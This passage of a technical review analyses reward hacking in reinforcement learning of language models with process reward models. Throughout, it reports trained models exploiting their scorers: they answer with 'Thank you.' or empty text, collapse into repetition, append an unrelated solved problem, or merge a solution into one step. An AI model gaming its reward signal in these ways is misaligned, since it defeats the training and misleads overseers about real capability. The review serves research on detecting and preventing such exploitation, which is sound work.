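| Three thinking steps and six correct solution steps | 8.11 | 0.75 |
| One harmless phrase | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The harmless phrase scores higher than a complete and correct solution under the minimum, but comes last under the sum. The min-form changes how credit is assigned within a failed attempt, so the model no longer drifts towards planning as a side effect of trying and failing. But if the model happens to write a response that consists only of planning, that response still earns a good return, far above that of a failed attempt.

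The new rule was still a large improvement. With PRM scores as the only reward, the best saved checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from verifiable rewards alone. But at about update 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM-based reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw the same kind of exploitation in all their runs with PRM scores alone.

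### "Thank you." and empty responses

After the late collapse, the model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues call this the most common outcome of training on the PRM alone.

They attribute this to the PRM scoring steps from left to right, without access to what follows. It gives a polite opening phrase a high score because the phrase is harmless in a normal response, where the solution can still follow. If the response ends there, no later step can receive a low score for the missing solution, and the minimum is the score of that single step.

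Ranking finished solutions by their worst step avoids this problem because the candidates are normally real attempts, but a model under training can produce responses unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

Cheng and colleagues consider the failure inevitable with current PRMs because of this left-to-right reading, but that seems too strong. By the end of a response, the PRM has read all the text and lacks only the information that the response is over. A PRM that also scored the end-of-sequence token, and whose training data included solutions broken off early, could mark down a response for ending after "Thank you." while still reading from left to right. Cheng and colleagues suggest two other remedies, verifiable rewards and PRMs that write out a judgement, but tested only the first.

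### Verifiable answers on a tenth of the problems

Training stayed stable on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the min-form return and reference answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. With this setup, all three models had higher average scores across the five benchmarks than with either kind of reward alone.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable only | PRM and a tenth verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
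| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

On a problem with a reference answer, an empty response gets a verifiable reward of 0 and a correct solution gets 1. The same network handles all the problems, and the prompt doesn't indicate which ones have reference answers, so behaviour learned on the 800 that do carries over to the rest.

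However, averaged over all problems, the verifiable reward adds at most 0.1 to the value of a correct solution. If the PRM's return for an empty response is more than 0.1 higher than for a correct one, the empty response still has the higher expected total. The verifiable reward also helps only if the model still solves some problems. If all eight responses to a problem are empty, they all get a verifiable reward of 0, so comparing them gives no verifiable signal. A few reference answers may therefore keep a model from drifting into empty responses, but they can't be expected to reverse the collapse once it has happened.

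The mixed setting's average of 53.3 is weaker evidence of higher accuracy than it looks. Much of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the mixed setting scored 82.5 and each of the others 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed setting averages 46.0, against about 45.3 for either reward alone. *Logs of PURE* also reports averages of 48.3 with 80 reference answers, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with all 8,000. AMC23 again accounts for most of the differences, with scores of 65.0, 82.5 and 72.5, so these results don't show that using a tenth of the answers is best.

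### A later collapse into repetition

Training also failed in the mixed setting, but there the responses grew longer. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same mixture but doubled the process rewards, and the run collapsed at update 365. They published curves of response length, truncation and repetition for this collapse.

Wrong responses had been longer and more repetitive than correct ones for some time, without harming training. At update 361, some responses with a correct final answer also hit the length limit or were highly repetitive for the first time. The checker scored only the final answer, so these responses received the full reward of 1. Rewards and accuracy fell sharply within five updates. By update 380, both correct and incorrect responses had become much longer and more repetitive.

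Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse by teaching the model that repetition is rewarded. The order of events is consistent with this. They also tried giving such responses 0 instead of 1, which didn't help much. They found that the model had switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their detector missed because it looked for identical stretches of text. The PRM missed this repetition too, which they attribute to its absence from the PRM's training data. The test therefore doesn't settle whether rewarded repetition started the collapse or was an early symptom of it.

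### Reruns with other reward models

An independent rerun has since produced the same near-empty responses. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used the PURE code with the min-form return to train the same three models, repeating each run with three random seeds. They plotted response length throughout, which let them measure the shortening and not only illustrate it.

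The two PRMs compared were both trained from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised PRM also used the human labels, while the unsupervised PRM instead used the base model's estimates of where the first error in each solution was likely to be.

The supervised PRM reproduced the collapse in all three models. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at around update 30 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B before update 50, while the 1.5B model lasted several hundred updates. In each case, response length dropped suddenly and the reward jumped. The models then wrote almost nothing, sometimes just a blank line, and received a reward of about 0.65. In some runs, the model later began to continue the instructions in the prompt instead, with sentences such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly."

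Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the 1.5B model, one mixed run collapsed earlier than the run without verifiable rewards. This is the most direct evidence against treating the one-tenth mixture as a general remedy. However, this PRM differed from PURE's, and whether a small share of verifiable rewards is enough depends on how highly the PRM scores an empty response.

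With the unsupervised PRM, the two mathematics models completed all 532 updates without signs of exploitation. Qwen2.5-7B still collapsed at around update 100, but into a different kind of response, which addressed the problem without answering it. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that the absolute value leads to two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. The PRM gave this sentence a score of 0.99.

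Both PRMs scored each step from the text up to that point, so left-to-right scoring can't explain the difference between them. To investigate further, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM in the same way as the supervised one, but on step labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-7B then stopped writing trivial responses. It exploited the new PRM by putting a complete solution into a single long step, which resembles a one-step failure that Cheng and colleagues had traced to the baseline. Changing only the labels had changed the failure from an empty response to a full solution without step breaks. Gadetsky and colleagues don't establish which property of the labels matters.

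Better error detection doesn't seem to prevent empty responses. The scores from PURE's PRM led to them, even though that PRM averages 57.5 on the four parts of ProcessBench, well above the unsupervised PRM's average of about 48.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a failure similar to the empty response. After GRPO training against a Qwen PRM, the model wrote the same line every time, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." According to the paper, this PRM penalises wrong steps but doesn't measure progress, so the safest response makes no mathematical claim. Against a PRM from another developer, Skywork, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. The reward fell when the researchers rephrased those responses, and they attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style.

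Other PRMs have driven length up. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tracks length and repetition while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary PRM. Responses became very long and repetitive, and accuracy fell as the reward rose. The PRM was built from Math-Shepherd, a dataset that labels a step by whether it can still lead to a correct final answer. A label for "likely to succeed" may favour longer text than a label for "no mistake so far". But these runs also differed from PURE's in their training problems and reward model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

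Zhang and colleagues avoided the repetition by tying the step rewards to the outcome. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is sound, given that all the earlier ones were, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The rewards then add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. None of the rewards can be positive, so summing them favours fewer steps, yet the paper reports no collapse into short responses. Their method reached 77.8% on MATH-500 without verifiable rewards in training, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.0% for PURE.

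None of these later runs repeats PURE's comparison between the sum and the minimum, so the evidence that summing causes planning without solving still comes from the original runs and their examples. The evidence for near-empty responses is much stronger, with length curves from several models and seeds.

### Reward models that see the whole response

If very short responses score well because the PRM can't see whether anything follows, giving it the whole response might help. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adds a second pass that takes the steps in reverse order, so later steps can influence the scores of earlier ones. A small network sets the weight of each direction at each step. A response that consists only of "Thank you." has no later steps, but the reverse pass could still help because it starts from the end of the response. Complete solutions normally end with a final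 answer, so a scorer trained on them might give a lower score to a polite phrase in that position. Whether it does depends on how it scores endings that were not in its training data.

Generative reward models can read the complete response before writing out a judgement, so Cheng and colleagues hoped they would recognise empty responses. *ScalePRM* trained against several of them, and the model under training learned to exploit a different weakness. It attempted the given problem, then added a second problem with its correct solution. The reward models gave the whole text a reward of 1.0, even when the attempt at the first problem had failed. In two of the variants, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. In another, training progressed smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed.

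*ScalePRM* deals with this through format rules that require a response to contain exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. An empty response would also break these rules, and a simple program can check them without a reference answer. But a polite phrase followed by a boxed guess would pass, so such rules can require a final answer without requiring the reasoning behind it.

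## How subtracting an average step reward penalises extra steps

The number of steps can fall even when the reward model scores every step sensibly. In one version of PURE, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward from the reward for each step, intending it as a baseline, and the model learned to write its whole response as a single step. Subtracting the average once would have been harmless, but subtracting it at every step penalises each extra step, so the model can reduce the total penalty by writing fewer steps.

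### Subtracting once or at every step

Suppose two responses to the same prompt each earn a total reward of 0.6, one over three steps of 0.2 each and the other over six steps of 0.1 each. Their advantages at the first step depend on what the algorithm subtracts.

| Amount subtracted | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 once | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 from every step | 0.3 | 0.0 |
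| −0.1 from every step | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Suppose two responses earn the same total reward, one in three steps and the other in six. Subtracting 0.5 once from each total leaves them equal. Subtracting an average step reward of 0.1 from every step lowers the shorter response's total by 0.3 and the longer one's by 0.6, so training favours the shorter response. If the average is -0.1, subtracting it adds 0.1 to every step, and training favours the longer response.

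In general, if an algorithm subtracts an average m from every step reward and then sums, the advantage at step t of a response with n steps is

Aₜ = Gₜ − m(n − t + 1).

The bracket counts the current step and all later ones. A baseline that depends only on the prompt, the current state or other responses leaves the expected update unchanged, but the number of remaining steps depends on what the model has yet to write. Averaged over many responses, the update is the one that would come from maximising

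expected total reward − m × expected number of steps.

If an extra step adds c to the total reward on average, subtracting the average step reward m from each step changes its contribution to c − m. When extra steps earn the average reward, c equals m and the subtraction removes the length bias. When they earn nothing, each one lowers the total by m.

### The one-step responses in PURE

In the version of PURE that failed, Cheng and colleagues calculated the baseline for each response from the other seven responses to the same problem. For each of those seven, they divided the total process reward by the number of steps. They then averaged the results and subtracted that average from each of the original response's step rewards before summing them. Their printed formula sums over token positions, but the bias they describe arises only if the average is subtracted once per step.

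They explain that when two responses have the same total process reward, this baseline penalises the one with more steps. Equal totals are common in PURE because the min-form's rescaled rewards add up to roughly the lowest step score. If every step scores 0.6, a three-step response gets three rewards of 0.2 and a six-step response gets six of 0.1, as in the table above. Extra steps can't raise the total, so c is about zero at best, and the subtraction makes it negative.

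The penalty also grows as responses lose steps, until only one step remains. If the other seven responses each have six steps and a total reward of 0.6, m is 0.1, and a response gains 0.1 for every step it drops. If the others have the same total over three steps, m is 0.2, and over two steps it is 0.3.

Subtracting the average step reward can also favour extra steps. PURE's reward model gives negative scores to steps that look wrong, so the average is negative if the model being trained usually makes a mistake somewhere. Subtracting a negative average raises the advantage with each extra step. Cheng and colleagues describe only the penalty on extra steps, which requires a positive average.

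The single step the model ended up writing had "an excessively large number of tokens". The model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the blank lines that separate steps, and still write as much text as before, or more. The number of steps collapsed but the response grew longer, so this is not answer-length collapse. The baseline explains why the steps disappeared, but not why the text grew, except that extra tokens within a step carried no penalty. If the steps had been blocks of a fixed number of tokens, the model could have reduced the penalty only by writing less.

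A single step also defeats the purpose of a process reward model, which then gives one score to the whole response.

Cheng and colleagues replaced this baseline with one subtracted once from each token's return-to-go. For each of the other responses, they add up the returns-to-go at all token positions and divide by the maximum generation length, which was 8,192 tokens in their runs. The number of steps in the response being evaluated no longer affects the amount subtracted.

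Dividing by the maximum length makes the baseline small when responses are short. Suppose one of the other responses has 400 tokens and earns 0.6 at its last token. Its return-to-go is 0.6 at each of the 400 positions, for a total of 240. Dividing that by the maximum length of 8,192 gives about 0.03, whereas dividing by the response's own length would give 0.6. Cheng and colleagues chose the maximum length to avoid a length bias, but either divisor should leave the expected update unchanged, because the baseline comes only from the other responses. Subtracting the baseline only once removes the penalty per step.

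A baseline close to zero does little to reduce noise, but this may not matter much here. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues also tried a version of another algorithm, REINFORCE++, without a baseline. It performed about as well as the others for the first 150 updates, then spiked around update 220.

### The same charge in process-reward GRPO

The process-reward version of GRPO has a similar charge per step, because it standardises the step rewards before summing them. If m is the mean of all the step rewards in the group and s is their standard deviation, the advantage is

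Aₜ = [Gₜ − m(n − t + 1)] / s.

The two responses in the example have nine steps between them and a combined reward of 1.2, so m is 0.133. Before the division, the first-step advantage is +0.2 for the three-step response and −0.2 for the six-step one. Training would make the short response more likely and the long one less likely, although both earned the same total reward.

After the mean is subtracted, a step that earns exactly the mean adds nothing to the total, but a correct step can score below the mean and lower it. Suppose the mean is 0.8 and a solution needs a difficult substitution to which the PRM gives 0.6. That step lowers the total by 0.2. If the routine steps after it score 0.9, each adds 0.1, so the model needs three of them before continuing scores higher than stopping just before the substitution. If the solution ends within two steps of the substitution, continuing scores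 no higher than stopping early, unless an outcome reward makes up the difference.

Whether subtracting the mean favours longer or shorter responses also depends on their quality. If each step scores 0.1 above the mean, ten steps add up to +1.0 and two to +0.2. If each step scores 0.1 below it, the totals are −1.0 and −0.2. Extra steps therefore raise the total for a good response and lower it for a poor one. On a problem that the model rarely solves, stopping early may be the easiest way to improve the total.

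This doesn't necessarily ruin training. In the original GRPO experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter model was more accurate on two benchmarks with process rewards than with outcome rewards. However, accuracy alone doesn't show what happened to answer length.

### PRPO's account of premature collapse

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of how below-average steps could shorten responses. Its method, Process Relative Policy Optimization, splits a response into segments and gives every token in a segment the same PRM score. A token's advantage is that score minus a mean. Unlike PURE and process-reward GRPO, PRPO adds nothing to this advantage for later segments.

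Their hypothesis concerns a response whose early tokens score below the mean and whose token at position t\* scores above it. Let −a be the average advantage of the t\* tokens before that position, and b the positive advantage of the token there. They predict that the text up to and including t\* becomes less likely if

a · t\* > b.

For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, twenty early tokens add up to a penalty of 2.0, which is more than the good token's 0.5 can offset. With four early tokens, the penalty is only 0.4, so the text becomes more likely.

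The derivation starts from the log-probability of the text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to that token's advantage. Ding and colleagues assume that updates to different tokens don't interfere with one another and have about the same average size. Under these assumptions, the change in the log-probability of the text is proportional to b − a · t\*. They describe the proof as incomplete because they didn't specify how the PRM's scores are distributed.

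They then argue that if the model is less likely to produce this text, it will tend to stop earlier. That doesn't follow, because the text up to t\* is one exact sequence of tokens, and the model can reach the same position with different tokens.

Suppose a model begins with one of two openings, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, or stops at once, with probability 0.1. If training lowers the first opening's probability to 0.3 and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, the second opening rises to 0.56 and stopping rises to 0.14. Most of the lost probability goes to the second opening. Stopping gains much more only if training also lowers the second opening's probability, so the outcome depends on how stopping compares with all the ways of continuing.

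Raising the mean makes a larger and b smaller, so it can also satisfy the condition without changing the expected update. This is because PRPO doesn't sum over later segments, so a fixed mean enters each token's advantage only once and acts as a baseline. The derivation doesn't account for this because it includes only the effect of one sampled response on its own probability, and leaves out the updates from other responses the model might have written. With only eight responses per prompt, the effects of the mean won't cancel exactly, so many negative advantages could still make training unstable, but that is a weaker claim than a systematic push towards stopping.

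Ding and colleagues also report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process advantages alone shortened its responses and eventually produced meaningless short strings. They say this matches the hypothesis, but they give no response lengths or training curve for this run, and no measurements of a, b or t\*. A PRM that gave high scores to short, harmless text could have produced the same result, as happened in other runs that used PRM scores alone.

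### Adding the outcome to every token

PRPO's remedy is to add the outcome advantage to the process advantage of every token:

A = (r − 0.5)/0.289 + (R − mean R of the group).

Here r is the PRM score of the token's segment and R is the outcome reward. The numbers 0.5 and 0.289, which stay fixed throughout training, are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose that half of the responses to a problem are correct, with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The PRM gives a score of 0.97 to a harmless phrase with no answer and 0.90 to each step of a correct solution. The process advantage is +1.63 for the phrase and +1.38 for the solution, so the phrase has the larger advantage. Adding the outcome changes these to +0.63 for the phrase and +2.38 for the solution. The solution now has the larger advantage, and the gap doesn't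 depend on how many steps it took.

As with PURE's verifiable rewards, this correction disappears if all eight responses are wrong, and the phrase is then ahead again.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 61.2% with GRPO to 64.4% with PRPO. On the 7B model, it rose from 69.8% to 72.0%. PURE reached 64.2% and 71.4%, so PRPO's lead over PURE amounts to one problem on the smaller model and three on the larger. PRPO did worse than GRPO in some comparisons, including the 2025 AIME problems, where the smaller model scored 4.2% with PRPO and 7.0% with GRPO.

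These runs can't show how the outcome term affects length, because the outcome reward penalised long responses. Above 1,024 tokens, the penalty was the number of tokens divided by 1,024, so it started at about 1, enough to cancel the reward for a correct answer. The runs with PURE had no such penalty, which also makes the comparison between the two methods less direct.

Ding and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed mean and standard deviation with values calculated from the current responses. The best accuracy was similar, at 64.0%, but accuracy fell suddenly to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. They believe that once the model had improved, necessary steps with slightly lower scores became outliers with very negative advantages, and that responses then ended too early. The paper shows accuracy for this run but not response length.

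The division probably contributed more than the subtraction. If scores in a group average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a necessary step that scores 0.70 gets −5, compared with +0.69 using the fixed values.

Accuracy also depended on where the segments began and ended. PRPO normally splits a response at up to five tokens where the model is least certain what to write next, so even a long response has at most six segments. Placing the splits at random reduced the 1.5B model's MATH accuracy to 2.4%, and splitting the text evenly reduced it to 29.8%. Ding and colleagues suggest that those segments mixed correct and incorrect reasoning, so training rewarded or penalised both together. These runs included the outcome term, but it didn't prevent the failure.

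### Centring rewards so that an average step is worth zero

Hou and colleagues subtract an average from every step reward to stop the paths in their recommendation system, ProRL, from growing to the ten-item limit. They measure the average step reward during the first training epoch, freeze it, and subtract it from every step reward in later epochs. An extra item then raises the total reward only if its own reward is above that average. When there are several scores, they subtract each score's average separately, divide by its standard deviation, and add the results.

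PURE's failed baseline made almost the same subtraction but had the opposite effect. The subtraction removes a bias towards longer responses when extra steps raise the total reward. For example, if three steps earn 0.6 in total and six earn 1.2, subtracting 0.2 per step leaves both paths at zero. PURE's min-form totals don't grow in this way, so there was no such bias to remove.

With centring and a single score as the reward, paths on the book dataset settled at three or four items. The full system, which combines three scores, was also worse at leading users to the target without centring. On the film dataset, users' predicted interest in the target rose by an average of 2.85 on a log scale with centring and 1.24 without it.

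Subtracting the average step reward makes the rewards average zero over all steps, but a step with a below-average gain becomes negative. If successive items bring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, subtracting their average of 0.3 changes these gains to +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The best path then ends after one or two items, even though the third would have brought a real gain. Hou and colleagues use a single average for all positions because the gains in their data stayed fairly stable from step to step, although for one score they declined slowly.

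Freezing the average can also bring back the incentive to lengthen paths, because the policy may learn to choose better items and raise its average gain above the frozen value. ProRL's paths grew from 1.6 items in the first epoch to 3.8 in the tenth. The frozen average may have caused this growth, or the policy may have learned to make good use of longer paths. Training ran for 50 epochs, but the reported lengths stop at the tenth.

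Subtracting a single average would cause a larger difficulty across mathematics problems, because the model handles some better than others. Suppose the average step score over all problems is 0.7, with 0.9 on easy problems and 0.5 on hard ones. Subtracting 0.7 gives an ordinary step a reward of +0.2 on an easy problem and −0.2 on a hard one. The model would then have an incentive to write more on easy problems and stop early on hard ones, even though the hard ones need more reasoning. Using a separate average for each prompt, as in process-reward GRPO, avoids this mismatch between problems but still penalises below-average steps within a problem.

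Even with centred rewards, path length depends on how the algorithm compares returns. Hou and colleagues trained five versions of their system on the film data with the same centred rewards, changing only this comparison.

| Method | What multiplies each step's update | Items, epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Total reward of the path | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | Total reward minus the group's mean | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
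| Return-to-go | Rewards from that step onwards | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| A2C | Advantage based on a value network | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| ProRL | Return-to-go minus the average return-to-go at that step | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

REINFORCE and GRPO ended near opposite limits on path length. This is surprising, because subtracting the group's mean reward should hardly alter the expected direction of the update. With 16 paths per user, it multiplies the expected update by 15/16. Hou and colleagues attribute the stable lengths of ProRL and return-to-go to less noisy advantages. In the first epoch, ProRL's advantages had about 6% of the variance of REINFORCE's, and GRPO's had 22%. Noise may well explain why a run drifts, but not why REINFORCE drifted towards short paths and GRPO towards long ones. Centring removes a systematic reason for paths to grow, but these runs show that it doesn't guarantee a stable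 length.

### Comparing responses at the same position

ProRL's baseline for step t is the average return-to-go at step t over the sampled paths that reached that step. The algorithm subtracts this baseline once from each path's return-to-go at step t, so a path with more steps left doesn't get a larger deduction.

In the example with a total reward of 0.6, the three-step response has returns-to-go of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the six-step response has 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both get an advantage of zero at the first step. At the third step, the returns-to-go average 0.3, so the short response gets −0.1 and the long one +0.1. This comparison no longer includes a penalty for every remaining step, but it is still noisy because responses at the same step can be at different stages of a solution. Here, the short response is about to finish and the long one is only halfway through. From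 the fourth step on, there is no other response to compare the long one with, so its advantage is zero.

*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar comparison to language models. The method, SPRO, needs no process reward model. It treats each token as a step and derives the token's reward from how much training has changed its probability:

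rₜ = β [log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)],

where π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the scale. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. SPRO adds up these rewards from the start of the response to token t. It then subtracts the average of the same sum over all responses to the prompt that reach token t. The result is the process advantage, which SPRO adds to GRPO's ordinary outcome advantage.

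If three of four responses have ended by token 500, the fourth is compared only with itself from then on. Its process advantage is zero for the rest of the text, so it gains nothing from being the longest. The paper concludes that the comparison introduces no length bias. The comparison does remove the simplest incentive to run on, since the process advantages at each position sum to zero over the responses that reach it. With only four responses per prompt, though, the end of the longest one is guided only by the outcome advantage.

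SPRO also sums the rewards up to a token, whereas ProRL sums those from a step onwards. When the model chooses token t, the earlier tokens are already fixed, so their rewards, like a baseline, do not change the update on average. The expected process update then depends mainly on the token's own reward, which is higher for tokens that training has already made more likely. This would reinforce an existing trend towards either shorter or longer responses, so it gives no clear reason to expect shorter ones.

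The researchers trained a 7B model, already fine-tuned on mathematics and programming, with SPRO and with GRPO, using the same data and main settings. SPRO's responses were nearly one-third shorter on average than GRPO's. After 400 updates, SPRO's average accuracy over six mathematics and programming benchmarks was 38.4%, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 22.8% before training. Since accuracy rose, the shorter responses seem to reflect useful brevity rather than answer-length collapse.

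The paper attributes the shorter responses mainly to comparing them at the same position. But SPRO also differs from GRPO in using process rewards, and no run changes only the comparison. PRIME, another process-reward method in the tests, pools token rewards from all positions and reached 36.0%, but it also uses a separately trained reward model, so it doesn't isolate the comparison either. SPRO and GRPO both divide the training loss by response length, so that division is unlikely to explain the difference.

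## How dividing by reward spread amplifies small step rewards

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weight on a step reward. Designers often multiply step rewards by 0.1 or 0.01 before adding them to the outcome reward, so that a correct answer always counts for more. But when every response in the group fails, they all get the same outcome reward, so any difference in reward comes from the steps. The division then makes that difference as large as it would be without the weight.

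### Four failed responses

Suppose four responses to the same prompt all fail and get an outcome reward of 0. Their step rewards add up to 1, 2, 3 and 4. If step rewards have a weight of 0.1, the total rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

- The mean is 0.25.
- Subtracting it leaves −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15.
- The standard deviation is 0.112.
- Dividing by it gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

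With a weight of 0.01, the rewards, their mean, the differences and the standard deviation are all ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same. In general, if λ is the weight, sᵢ a response's step total, s̄ the mean of these totals and σ their standard deviation, then

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ.

Without the division, the largest advantage would be 0.15 at the first weight and 0.015 at the second.

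If each step earns 1, the totals in this example are also step counts. The four-step response gets +1.34 and the one-step response gets −1.34, so training favours more steps. If each step earns −1 instead, the signs swap and the one-step response gets +1.34. In both cases, these values are larger in magnitude than the ±1 that right and wrong answers get in a group with two of each.

The weight does matter once a response succeeds. Suppose the response with a step total of 1 is correct and earns an outcome reward of 1. The table gives the difference in advantage between two of the failed responses, those with step totals of 4 and 2.

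| Group | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All four fail | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| One succeeds | 0.57 | 0.05 |

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, every attempt fails in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of sixteen. At a success rate of 50%, every attempt fails in only 6% of groups of four. The step reward therefore has the most influence on hard problems, where the outcome reward is often the same for every attempt.

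Groups in which every response succeeds have the same problem. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) penalised the text that a reasoning model writes after it first reaches its answer. When all the answers in a group are correct, only this penalty varies, so dividing by the spread cancels its weight. The weight still mattered over a whole GRPO run, where a penalty of 0.0002 per token gave 4.0% higher accuracy than one of 0.0005, but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. This is probably because the weight doesn't cancel in groups with both right and wrong answers.

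Dividing by the standard deviation is useful when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with such rewards, a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards if we divide, and to the square of that if we don't. Division raises the weight of a prompt that the model solves once in sixteen attempts from about a quarter to about half that of a prompt it solves half the time. This helps the model learn from rare successes, but division also amplifies any small step rewards that remain when no attempt succeeds.

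### Where the cancellation stops

The cancellation is not quite exact when the code adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, give the exact advantage for a group whose answers all agree:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄) / (σ + ε/λ).

They set ε to 0.000001. In the four-response example, a weight of 0.01 makes ε/λ only 0.0001, which is negligible next to the σ of 1.12. The weight would have to fall to about one in a million to halve the advantages. A larger ε would restore some of the weight's effect. With ε = 0.1 and a weight of 0.01, the largest advantage falls from 1.34 to 0.13.

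Other rewards and penalties can also outweigh the step reward. Suppose the failed response with a step total of 4 loses 0.1 for an invalid format. With a step-reward weight of 0.01, its advantage drops from +1.34 to −1.70, the lowest in the group. With a weight of 0.1, its advantage is +0.90, tied for the highest, so the weight again affects the advantage.

The step reward has no effect if every response gets the same step total, as may happen once the model has learned to earn the maximum. But if the totals differ even slightly, dividing by their spread can turn that difference into a large advantage. *CONCUR* (2026) gives an example with eight correct responses, seven of which have the same auxiliary score while the eighth scores slightly lower. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.47 however small the difference. In a second group, four responses are correct with a full auxiliary score and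 four are wrong. By the same calculation, each wrong response gets −1.87, so a correct response with a trivial flaw can be penalised more than a wrong one. This happens even though the method standardises the two rewards separately, as does *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves a limit on this amplification. When advantages are standardised with the sample standard deviation, none in a group of K responses can exceed (K − 1)/√K in absolute value, which is 1.5 for four responses and 3.75 for sixteen.

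Amplifying a small reward can also be useful if the reward favours better reasoning. Gwak and Ritter gave each response +1 if it matched the majority answer and −1 otherwise, then added a score between −0.05 and +0.05 based on how the model's uncertainty varied over the response. After two passes over 30 competition problems, a small Qwen3 model averaged 2.08 percentage points higher on four benchmarks than with the majority reward alone. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from groups in which all the answers agreed.

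### The Dark Room experiments

The most extensive test of this amplification is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a July 2026 preprint by Yu Wang. The title refers to the philosophical puzzle of why an agent that tries to minimise surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

Wang trained language models to act in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps per episode. The model earned a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted what it would observe next, and a program checked the prediction. The step reward was the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by 0.1. These rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so their sum over an episode is at most 0.1 in absolute value, or 1% of the reward for success.

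The study lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. Wang registered each prediction before the runs it covered had finished. The results come from ALFWorld, the shopping simulation WebShop and a synthetic puzzle environment, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward throughout while dividing by the group's standard deviation collapsed, nine on ALFWorld and two on WebShop. In the puzzle environment, the small model's success rate was already too low for a collapse to show.

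Wang then varied the weight tenfold on ALFWorld, using the 4B model.

| Weight on the prediction reward | Typical size of the largest advantages | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

Advantages this large were possible because the code standardised the rewards for single steps, pooling up to 200 of them from the group's four episodes. With that many values, an advantage can reach about 14, whereas standardising the four episode totals would limit it to 1.5. The prediction rewards nearly cancel over an episode, but the code divides them by the spread before they cancel.

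The sweep alone doesn't prove that the prediction reward's weight cancelled out, because a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions was pooled with that reward. If the penalty supplied most of the spread, changing the prediction reward's weight would also have had little effect. Wang acknowledges this and relies on a further comparison, in which runs with the penalty but no prediction reward did not collapse.

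Removing the division prevented the collapse. The next table gives the 4B model's success rates on ALFWorld, first averaged over the last six checks during training and then measured in a larger test of 140 games.

| Prediction reward | Divides by standard deviation | Last six checks | 140 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes, but all-fail groups dropped | Yes | 39.6% | 40.7% |
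| Yes | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the division by reward spread, so they are the clearest evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse. Dropping the groups in which every episode failed also prevented the collapse, even with the division in place. In the larger test, this run performed about as well as the original baseline. The prediction reward didn't help in any of these runs.

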